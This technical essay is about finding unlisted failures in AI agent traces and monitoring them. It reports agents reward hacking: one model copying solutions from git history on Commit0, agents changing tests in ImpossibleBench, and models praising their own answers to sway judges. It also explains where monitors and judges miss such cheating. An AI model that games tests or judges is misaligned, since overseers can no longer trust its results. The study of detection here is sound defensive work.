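The results for random sampling are about what you would expect from how common the misbehaviour was. On Commit0, 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions exploited the git history, so someone reading actions at random should find one after about six. In ImpossibleBench, only 1.1% of actions were clear cases, so finding one should take about 90 actions. Hodoscope therefore saved the most reading where misbehaviour was rare.

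Comparing groups made a large difference only in ImpossibleBench. In the other two sets, reading the git history probably formed a cluster dense enough for a reviewer to find by looking at the most common actions. The result of 62 also varied greatly between repetitions. Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where raw commands may have clustered by project name instead of by purpose. Choosing actions only for their distance from one another did worse on average than random order, because it favours isolated oddities.

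The cluster-based method, HDBSCAN, groups the other models' actions into clusters and flags any action that fits none of them, but it can't distinguish a one-off action from one the suspect model performs often. Hodoscope searches for regions where the suspect model's actions are dense and the other models' actions are sparse. It did better than HDBSCAN even though the researchers used the correct answers to pick HDBSCAN's best cluster size for each set, which a real user couldn't do.

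These ranks are positions in the list for the group that misbehaved, and a reviewer wouldn't know in advance which group that was. Commit0 has 15 lists, one for each model, but a reviewer could check the top entry of each by reading only 15 actions. A random search through all 15 models would need to read about 113 actions on average to find copying by MiniMax-M2.5, though it might find another model's copying first. The measure is therefore unrealistic, but it doesn't clearly favour Hodoscope.

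A bigger uncertainty is whether the reviewer would recognize the problem. The researchers made each discovery in less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions, but they were experts on cheating by coding agents, and two of the three problems were already public. Someone less familiar with the field might read "git log" and accept the model judge's assessment that it was routine. The red colour at least gives that person a reason to ask why one model runs the command so much more than the others.

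### Giving the discoveries to a judge

After a reviewer finds a new kind of misbehaviour, the obvious next step is to describe it to an automatic judge. Zhong and colleagues added six cheating actions from their ImpossibleBench map, with comments, to a judge's prompt. The original prompt already included instructions to look for cheating and a rule that changing the tests was never acceptable.

They measured AUC, which is the chance that a judge gives a higher suspicion score to a random dishonest run than to a random honest one. They also measured the share of dishonest runs that the judge catches when its threshold allows false alarms on 5% of honest runs.

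| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples | Caught without examples | Caught with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped the two weaker judges but lowered the strongest one's detection rate by 28 points. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it could already recognize these patterns and that the examples led it to overlook other forms of cheating. The examples may also have led it to rate honest code as more suspicious. Four of the six showed special-purpose code added to ordinary source files, which can look like a legitimate fix. If more honest runs get high scores, the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 5%, and more dishonest runs fall below it. The experiment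 can't separate these explanations, because the researchers didn't vary the number or choice of examples.

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) did a similar study of driving in *Enhancing Robot Safety via MLLM-Based Semantic Interpretation of Failure Data*. They had a model infer the causes of collisions and near misses in dashcam videos and group them into types, such as following too closely or turning across traffic. A monitor given these types detected 71.4% of dangerous events in new videos, up from 42.8% without them, but false alarms rose from 14.7% to 27.5%. In either setting, a designer who adds a newly discovered type of failure would have to test the judge again, on honest runs as well as bad ones.

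### Showing a judge several runs at once

Comparing runs can also help a judge that has no examples of cheating. Deshpande and colleagues built TRACE, a set of 517 coding runs. Of these, 249 were honest and the rest contained reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The researchers showed models the runs either one at a time or in groups of up to ten and asked them to find the dishonest ones.

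The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it was given one run at a time and 63% when it could compare runs. The score is the average of F1 for honest and dishonest runs, where F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of runs of that kind it found. Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 34 points when it was given runs in groups of ten. On single runs, it never labeled an honest run dishonest, but it missed most of the dishonest ones.

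Random guessing would score about 50% on an evenly split set, so the judges were poor on single runs and only moderately good on groups. They did better on groups with a larger share of honest runs, which fits the idea that the honest runs served as a reference. If most runs in a group involve cheating, the cheating may look normal to the judges.

TRACE doesn't show that comparison finds unlisted failures in real use. Claude Opus 4.5, which was also one of the judges, wrote the runs from a taxonomy of 54 kinds of reward hacking, including honest runs as counterparts to the same kinds. The judges didn't see the taxonomy, but every hack they had to find came from it.

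### How categories return through the features

Hodoscope has no list of failures, but its summary prompt is a kind of schema. The model gets about ten words for the action and ten for the motive, and must leave out file paths, library names and the content of successful output. Two actions that do the same thing in different projects should therefore get nearly identical summaries.

Hodoscope's method works because its summaries describe an action such as reading a file the same way in any project. But reading an ordinary source file and reading a file of customers' passwords could then both be summarized as "Read lines from a source file". By the encoding argument, no calculation based on those summaries can separate the two. Hodoscope keeps the original commands, so a reviewer who opens the right one will see the difference, but nothing on the map would lead them to choose that point over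 thousands of similar ones.

Hodoscope's unit of analysis, the single action, is also a category, so the tool can miss an error that comes from the order or combination of actions. For example, an agent might read one customer's address and then include it in an email to another customer. Reading an address and sending an email are both normal, and neither action's summary would show the error. Omissions are a little easier to find. If one model rarely runs the tests before finishing, the part of the map for running tests will turn blue for that model, although the ranked list gives priority to red areas.

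The reference set also limits which failures can stand out. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the signal weakens when misbehaviour is equally common in all groups. In the three-model example, if every model reads the git history with a density of 0.9, the difference is zero. RubricCraft's comparison of attempts has the same weakness. A designer can partly compensate by using several reference sets, because each hides different failures.

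| Reference set | What can stand out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Other models on the same tasks | A shortcut that one model uses much more than the rest | A shortcut that all of them use equally |
| The same model on other tasks | Behaviour caused by a flaw in one benchmark or tool | A bad habit that the model has everywhere |
| Runs from before an update | A fault that the update introduced | A fault that was already there |
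| Runs marked as successful | A step unlike those that usually lead to success | Bad steps in runs that passed anyway |

Misbehaviour that occurs only once or twice may also stay hidden, because it forms no visible cluster. Researchers in other fields have worked on this problem. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) presents a method for detecting rare anomalies that lie within the normal range of the data. The method compares the data with an anomaly-free reference set and identifies the regions where they differ. Applying it to agents would require a large set of runs known to contain no misbehaviour, which is difficult to establish if nobody knows what kinds to look for.

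### Why "unusual" depends on the description

More data alone would not solve these problems. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even a designer who knew exactly how likely every event was could not reliably find anomalies by picking out the unlikely ones, because an event's density depends on how the designer represents it.

Suppose a measurement x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. Values near 0 then have the lowest density, so they look the most unusual. Now let the designer record y = x² instead. No information is lost, since x is the square root of y. To get the new density, divide the old one by the rate at which y changes with x:

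density of y = 2x / 2x = 1

The density of y is the same everywhere, so no value of y is more unusual than any other. A third description, z = 1 − √(1 − x²), even reverses the order. Its density is 2(1 − z), which is highest near 0. Here are the densities of two events under all three descriptions:

| Event | Density of x | Density of y | Density of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.99 |
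| x = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.87 |

A detector that flags low densities would flag the first event if it used x, neither if it used y, and the second if it used z. Le Lan and Dinh prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a designer can choose a reversible description that gives every point almost any density, and therefore almost any ranking.

Few people would record z, but designers do choose between seconds per call and calls per second, or between a run's length and its logarithm. The theorem shows that a detector's success depends on an assumption about which description is suitable, and that more data can't replace the assumption. It doesn't show that such choices usually ruin a detector.

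Probabilities of whole ranges don't have this problem. The chance that x is below 0.1 is 1%, and so is the chance that y is below 0.01, because both describe the same event. But the designer has to choose the ranges, and Le Lan and Dinh point out that categories involve a similar choice. Suppose an agent reads the git history in ten slightly different ways, once each. Counting every command separately gives ten rare events, but counting them under "look up information" gives none, because that category also includes hundreds of ordinary file reads.

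Comparing two groups' densities helps because a reversible change of description multiplies both by the same factor at any given point. If one density is four times the other, the ratio stays at four. Le Lan and Dinh therefore consider ratios more promising, but the designer still has to choose the second group, which means guessing where anomalies will be.

Hodoscope subtracts densities instead of dividing them, so it gets only part of this benefit. At each point, a reversible change of the map divides the difference by the same factor as the densities. A red area stays red, but it may no longer be the reddest, so the order of review can change. Summarizing isn't reversible, and whatever the summaries leave out is missing from both groups.

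### Learning only from successful runs

A designer may have no second group to compare with, but most working agents produce successful runs. One-class learning uses only these successful runs to model what normal runs look like, then scores new runs by how far they depart from that model.

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, apply this to finding the faulty steps in a failed run. Their method, OAT, represents each step by the numbers a language model computes internally while writing it, rather than by a written summary. It averages these numbers and compresses them to 64. A small neural network learns how the 64 numbers change over a successful run. It then uses that pattern to reconstruct the numbers for each step of a failed run, and the step's anomaly score is the squared distance between the actual and reconstructed numbers.

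Yeh and colleagues trained OAT on about 80% of their 103 successful runs and tested it on 88 failed ones. F1 combines the share of flagged steps that were faulty with the share of faulty steps that the method flagged. The last column is the AUC, which would be about 0.5 for random scores.

| Method | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| OAT | 0.435 | 0.629 |
| Isolation Forest, an older anomaly detector | 0.411 | 0.589 |
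| One step chosen at random | 0.255 | 0.529 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.212 | 0.509 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.181 | 0.515 |

OAT was also hundreds of times faster than the judges, and it outperformed them on failed runs from other agents and tasks. But the older detector, which looks at each step separately, came close to OAT on the original tasks, so most of the advantage over the judges doesn't depend on modelling how a run develops. And an AUC of 0.629 means that a faulty step gets a higher score than a sound one only about 63% of the time.

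OAT is useful for finding where to start reading a run that is known to have failed, but it isn't suited to deciding whether a run failed. Yeh and colleagues set its threshold to flag about 20% of steps in successful runs. Those runs average seven steps, so if the flags were independent, about four in five successful runs would contain at least one. Even in a failed run, Yeh and colleagues note, OAT may flag steps that didn't cause the failure and miss the one that did.

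The test and the reference set also depend on hand-designed categories. The researchers labelled a step as faulty only if it contained invented information, a wrong tool argument or a badly handled error message. They left out 12 runs whose failures the agent hadn't caused, including some in which a search service kept timing out. These choices make sense for studying the agent's mistakes, but the results don't show whether OAT can find any other kind of failure.

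The reference set depends on what counts as success. If a designer had trained such a detector on MiniMax-M2.5's successful Commit0 runs, copying from the git history would have counted as normal, and an honest attempt to write the code might have looked like the anomaly. The comparison needs some data that the problem hasn't affected. The ozone readings, for example, stood out only because values outside the polar region stayed normal.

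### Failures that leave the data looking normal

Some failures change how measurements relate to each other while each measurement keeps its usual range and frequency. Suppose half of all customers who ask for a refund are entitled to one, and the agent pays exactly those customers. A faulty update then makes it pay the other half instead.

| | Share entitled | Share paid | Share paid correctly |
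|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| After the update | 50% | 50% | 0% |

A detector that monitors the first two columns separately will miss the change, however much data it has, but one that monitors entitlement and payment together will detect it immediately. Whether a detector finds a change therefore depends on which features it combines.

In *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) study failures of this type in systems that record several measurements over time. They define unknown unknowns as situations that were absent from development and testing, and that come from a change in how the system works without a shift in the distribution of its data. They found that most existing test sets for anomaly detectors contain such a shift, so a good score on them is little evidence that a detector can catch these failures. They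 built eight new test sets without such a shift, and existing detectors did much worse on them.

They also found that common scoring practices make detectors look better than they are. In one, called point adjustment, a detector that flags a single moment of a long fault gets credit for the whole fault. In another, researchers choose the detector's threshold using the test data and its answers. With both practices, even simple methods that had learned nothing could match or beat the published detectors. A designer who tests a trace monitor should fix the threshold beforehand and should not count one flagged step as finding every faulty step.

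Banerjee and Gupta's own detector works out equations for how the measurements affect one another, then checks whether new data still fit them. With neither scoring practice in use, it did better than the other detectors on all eight new test sets and on six existing ones from real systems. The new sets contain the kind of failure it was designed to find, so the six existing ones are better evidence that it is more widely useful.

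Agents that write a world model already do something similar when they compare its predictions with what happens. Nobody can write equations for the whole task of handling refunds or editing documents, but a monitor can track relationships between events as well as separate counts. It could record how often a payment follows an approved request, or how often an email goes to the customer whose file the agent has just read. A reviewer could then investigate a sudden fall in either rate, even if the number of payments and emails stayed the same.

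## Estimating what the categories still miss and revising them

A designer who has listed possible failures and searched the traces for anomalies will still have missed some failures. Nobody can count these directly, but four methods give rough estimates from data that most teams already have or can collect. Each method can make a monitor look better than it is, for a different reason.

### Hiding a known failure type

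One test is to remove a known failure type from the monitor's list and count how many of those failures it still catches. Suppose a refund monitor catches 45 of 50 double refunds when "double refund" is on its list. The designer deletes that entry, along with every example and instruction that mentions it, and runs the monitor again. If it now catches 20 of the 50, under any label, it misses 60% of the undescribed failures. This gives a value for U, the miss rate on unlisted failures, which the benchmark for monitors did not measure.

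In *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025) ran a larger version of this test on three collections of conversations in which the chatbot's last reply contains an error, such as ignoring a question or contradicting common sense. They hid a quarter, half or three quarters of the error types during training, then measured how often a system assigned an error to the right type. In their own method, SEEED, a language model summarizes each conversation, and a program groups similar conversations. If a group matches no known type, a language model writes a definition for it.

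These are the accuracies with a quarter of the types hidden:

| Collection | SEEED, known types | SEEED, hidden types | GPT-4o, known types | GPT-4o, hidden types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDI-Error | 41% | 34% | 19% | 11% |
| Soda-Eval | 41% | 39% | 33% | 0% |
| ABCEval | 46% | 68% | 47% | 25% |

SEEED's advantage on hidden types shrank as more types were hidden. With three quarters hidden, it scored 32% on Soda-Eval and 50% on ABCEval, compared with 31% and 49% for GPT-4o.

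The comparison gives little evidence of how GPT-4o handles a failure that nobody has described, because the prompt defined every type and left out only the examples of the hidden types. The result for Phi-4, a smaller model, is more relevant to monitors. After training on only the known types, it often answered "No Error Found", even though its training data never included that answer.

Every conversation in the test ended in an error, so the systems only had to classify errors, not detect them. SEEED also required the total number of error types in advance, which a designer looking for unknown failures can't know.

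A more basic weakness of hiding a type is that someone must already have thought of it. Known types may be more obvious than the remaining ones, so the test may understate the miss rate. Double refunds are probably also described in a capable model's training data, so deleting the entry from its prompt doesn't really hide it. Repeating the test with each type in turn gives a range of miss rates, and the highest is probably the safest guide.

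### Reading a random sample

A second method is open coding, in which a person reads raw traces without a list and writes down anything that looks wrong. The traces should be a random sample of the runs that the monitor passed. If a share p of those runs contain a failure, the chance that n random traces contain none is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of finding no failures in 300 traces is about 4.9%, so 300 clean traces give about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A single failure among the 300 raises this upper limit to about 1.6%. For other sample sizes with no failures, the limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of traces.

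A rate of 1% may still be too high. An agent that handles 100,000 requests a month could have 1,000 undetected failures, and a sample of those requests could still contain none of them.

The 1% limit from a clean sample of 300 also assumes that the reader recognizes every failure. The designer can estimate the share the reader recognizes by mixing known failures into the sample. If the reader finds 15 of 20, the limit rises to 1% divided by 0.75, or about 1.3%. Even that is probably too low, since unfamiliar failures are harder to recognize than planted ones. And if the trace doesn't show whether a search was complete, the reader can't tell from it that records are missing.

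### Counting the types seen only once

Suppose a team has collected 80 failures and sorted them into types, 12 of which occur exactly once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new type:

types seen once / failures collected = 12 / 80 = 15%

To see why this works, suppose the 80 failures arrived in random order. The last one was a new type only if no other failure in the sample shares its type. That is true of 12 of the 80, so the chance is 15%. This estimate is per failure, not per run, so if 4% of runs fail, about 0.6% of runs will show a new type of failure.

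*An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which applies the method to a clustering algorithm, points out that it needs no assumption about how common the various types are, but varies a lot in small samples. By chance, the 12 could easily have been 7 or 18. There is also a guaranteed upper limit. With n failures, s types seen once and confidence 1 − δ, it is:

s/n + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / n)

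For the 80 failures at 95% confidence, this comes to 15% plus 57%, or about 72%. The formula is very conservative because it has to hold for every possible mix of types, but 80 failures are still too few for a strong guarantee.

This limit is valid only if the team chose the sample size in advance. In practice, developers check the results repeatedly and stop when the results look good enough. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive a limit that remains valid however often developers check. They tested it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, using a language model to identify failures and a program to group them into 538 types. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new type of failure.

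That figure is valid only if the failure labels are correct. If a model labels the sessions and overlooks some failures, the limit will be too low, so Li and colleagues have people check part of its work. One version needed only 896 careful labels but 8,943 sessions. Another used a careful label whenever the model was unsure, and it needed more labels (3,297) and more sessions (6,291) than labelling everything carefully. In both versions, every real failure must have some chance of being checked, or the model could keep missing the same kind of failure. Their own data has such a gap, because they looked for failures only in the 1,033 sessions that an earlier judge had scored poorly and counted all the others as free of failures.

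The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides the types. If the team had put all 80 failures under "bad answer", no type would have occurred only once and the estimate would have been zero. Splitting "wrong refund amount" by currency would probably raise the estimate. Two estimates are therefore comparable only if the failures were sorted by the same rules.

Repeated failures can make the estimate far too low. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) describes a sequence in which every item appears at least twice in a row. Only the first and last items in a sample can then appear just once, so the estimate is close to zero. But if the items come in groups of two or three and there are very many kinds, the next item will be new about 40% of the time. A similar pattern can occur when an agent retries a faulty command or when one bug affects 20 customers on the same afternoon. The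 team should count each such incident once.

### Comparing two reviewers

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Software engineers have long used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed.

Suppose two reviewers read the same traces separately. One finds 20 problems and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, so together they have found 25. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's problems. If that reviewer also found half of all the problems, the 15 are half of the total:

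20 × 15 / 10 = 30

About five problems therefore remain unfound. Chapman's estimate, a version for small samples, adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which gives a total of 29.5 problems.

The calculation assumes that finding a problem in one review doesn't make it more or less likely to be found in the other. This assumption fails when reviewers share a rubric. Suppose there are 60 problems and the rubric covers 30 of them. The first reviewer finds 20 of the 30, the second finds 15, and they have 10 in common, as expected by chance. Neither finds any problems outside the rubric. The estimate is still 30 problems in total, with five unfound, but 35 are actually unfound.

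The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which studies references in a computer-checked mathematical proof, describes an earlier use of the method that searched for references by label and by name. Writers who had given a label had little reason to give the name too, so the two searches overlapped less than chance would predict. The same error occurs when reviewers divide the work between them or when their reports are poorly matched. If the reviewers describe two of the ten shared problems so differently that nobody recognizes the matches, the overlap falls to eight and the estimate rises to 37.5.

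Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on agent sessions where the true number of actions was known. The experiment replayed recorded sessions while shutting down and restarting parts of the logging system, then estimated the number of actions from the overlap between the incomplete logs. Each run in the main test had 316 to 353 actions. When two logs lost records in the same outages, the estimate was on average 54 actions too low, and the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs.

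Adding the final state of the environment as another source raised this to 269 of 277. The final state also misses actions, but for a different reason, since later actions can overwrite the effects of earlier ones. Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs because of technical faults, most of them probably caused by the laptop that ran the test. Counting all 23 as misses gives 269 of 300, just below the 90% target, so the test doesn't show that the method met it.

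The output doesn't show when the method has failed. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened.

Two copies of the same model with the same prompt are likely to miss the same problems, as the two logs did. A better pair would be one reviewer who reads traces and another who starts from customer complaints or account balances.

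### Criteria that change during grading

Reading samples and comparing reviewers' judgments will turn up failures that don't fit the existing categories. Reviewers also tend to change their standards as they grade, often without meaning to.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs, and reports how nine practitioners used it. The task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. The participants approved or rejected outputs, and EvalGen looked for checks that agreed with their grades. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading, a problem the paper calls "criteria drift".

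Some participants added a grading criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of them also twice rejected an output only to be consistent with earlier grades.

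Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. The researchers compare this to courts, which keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive, and to teachers, who adjust a marking scheme when they see common mistakes and then regrade earlier work. The study was small and covered a single task, so it can't show how often criteria drift elsewhere.

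Whether drift is an improvement depends on the change. A person who notices that an agent pasted numbers in place of formulas and adds a criterion about it has learned something about the task. Someone who relaxes "all" to "most" may have realized the original rule was too strict, or may have lowered the standard to fit what the model produces.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) compared criteria written by experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching, ordinary users and five language models. Each group wrote criteria for the same tasks, once after reading only the prompt and again after seeing outputs. The criteria drifted, and all three groups converged on features that the outputs contained. The experts and users still responded to errors and gaps in the outputs, but the models did not. Szymanski and colleagues warn that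 models used alone could reinforce errors and produce criteria that overfit flawed responses.

The experts often wrote their most distinctive criteria, such as preventing misconceptions, before they saw any output. It therefore makes sense to have people write criteria from the task alone and to keep that version. When someone later proposes a change, the designer can ask a person who knows the task but hasn't seen the outputs whether the reason for the change is convincing. The designer can also test the change on new traces whose outcomes are known from another source, such as customers' later refund disputes. If the new criterion doesn't predict those outcomes better than the old one, it may only describe the examples that prompted it.

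Examples of newly found cheating made the strongest judge in the Hodoscope study catch fewer dishonest runs, so even a genuine discovery can make detection worse.

### Rubrics that change during training

Some researchers now revise rubrics automatically while training a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to each task, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If a rubric provides the score, the model may learn to exploit whatever the rubric leaves out. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) cites models that learned to praise their own answers with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often led the judge to rate the advice as relevant.

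The method starts with a human-written rubric for each task. During training, a second model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. The second model turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into about eight new criteria, which count towards the score along with the original ones.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the training signal is at most a fixed multiple of the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, but the refund example showed that this isn't always true. The instructions also require the second model to base any criterion it adds on one of the answers, so the method will probably miss a fault that every answer shares, as RubricCraft's repairs did.

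Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, apply a similar idea to agents that carry out long tasks with many tools. A judge proposes criteria from the task description, then adds more after reading each of six attempts. It drops any criterion that no attempt failed, since it can't separate the attempts. The score for an attempt is:

(criteria passed − criteria failed) / (criteria passed + criteria failed)

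The judge also names the steps responsible for each verdict, and training gives those steps more of the credit or blame.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu et al., 2026) changes less of the rubric at a time. It trains models to write video scripts, and it replaces a criterion only when all eight scripts for a request get full marks on it. Each update replaces at most three criteria. In one example, every script included all the elements the request called for, so the new criterion tested whether the plot explained its events. A script that presented its ghost as a fear of failure then scored zero, because the fear didn't explain the supernatural events.

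All three studies measured the results with tests that did not change during training:

| Study | Test | Fixed rubric | Changing rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | AlpacaEval, win rate | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| Rezaei and colleagues | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | AppWorld, standard tasks | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | AppWorld, tasks with unfamiliar apps | 59.4 | 61.5 |
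| Tian and colleagues | Twelve measures of script quality | 72.0 | 75.8 |

Changing the rubric helped in every row, but the gains were mostly small. Much of the improvement in the first row disappears after adjusting for length, so the model may have won partly by writing longer answers. DRACO raised its base model's score on the standard tasks from 69.4 to 85.3, but a fixed rubric with the same method of assigning credit reached 81.9. When the model in training also acted as the judge, the score was only 81.1.

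How the rubric changed also mattered. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, two other revision methods did worse than the fixed rubrics they started from. Replacements that penalized an observed flaw led to a score of 75.8, compared with 74.0 for those that rewarded a desired quality. In blind comparisons of 60 pairs of scripts, human raters preferred the flaw-based version in 38 and the fixed-rubric version in 13.

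Dropping criteria that every output passes suits training but not a monitor, for the same reason as Rubricon's similar advice.

### Keeping scores comparable

A score can change because the agent changed or because the criteria did. In the study by Tian and colleagues, the same scripts that had full marks on the old criteria averaged 82% on the flaw-based criteria that replaced them, so the whole drop came from the change in rubric.

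Suppose a monitor flagged 4.0% of runs in March. The designer adds two failure types, and in April it flags 6.0%. To find out whether the agent got worse, the designer can grade both months with both lists:

| | March traces | April traces |
|---|---|---|
| Old list | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| New list | 5.8% | 6.0% |

Each row shows how much the agent changed, and each column how much the list changed. The agent's failure rate rose by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, and almost all the increase came from the new list. Without regrading, the designer might have blamed an April update.

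Regrading works only if the team has kept the raw traces, including complete tool results. If it stored only the old labels, it can't tell which old runs belong in a new category. The team also has to use the same judge model, because a newer one may apply the same criteria differently. If regrading every trace is too expensive, the team can grade a random sample with both lists. With about 2,000 traces, it can estimate a rate near 5% to within a percentage point.

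The list should also have a stable core of perhaps five to ten serious failures whose wording and evidence requirements never change. The team can track how often those failures occur over the years, and report newer categories separately until their definitions stop changing. If the wording of a core item is wrong, the team can add a corrected version and use both versions for a while.

It also helps to collect proposed changes to the categories and make them together, for instance once a quarter, because each revision makes later results harder to compare with earlier ones. A dangerous new failure shouldn't wait, but the team can add a check for it immediately and leave it out of the main score until the next revision.

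### When to add, split, merge or retire a category

Each new category adds a check that can raise false alarms, even if the category is correct. If every check raises a false alarm on 1% of good runs, and the alarms are independent, ten checks will flag about 10% of good runs and 30 checks will flag about 26%. A change to the categories should therefore lead someone to act differently, and it should work on traces other than the ones used to devise it.

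| Change | When to make it | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Several failures share a cause, and no existing category leads to the right response | Three separate incidents, or one severe one; two people apply the definition consistently to fresh traces; false alarms on good runs stay acceptable |
| Split | Failures in one category need different repairs | A recorded fact separates the two groups, and still does so in traces that nobody used to propose the split |
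| Merge | People confuse two categories and respond to both in the same way | Regraded traces show that no past decision would have been different |
| Retire | The failure can no longer happen, or another check catches it | The team has removed the tool or permission involved, or the other check catches planted examples |

Three incidents is a rule of thumb, similar to OPINE-World's requirement of at least three observations in one of the new groups before it accepts a split. The incidents should be separate, because 20 failures from one outage are evidence of only one cause. When the failure is severe, such as sending one customer's records to another, a single confirmed case is enough to justify adding a check, and the team can refine the definition later.

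A long period without detections is not enough reason to retire a category, because a developer may have broken the check by renaming a field. Planting an example of the error, as in the first test in the list, will show whether the check still works.
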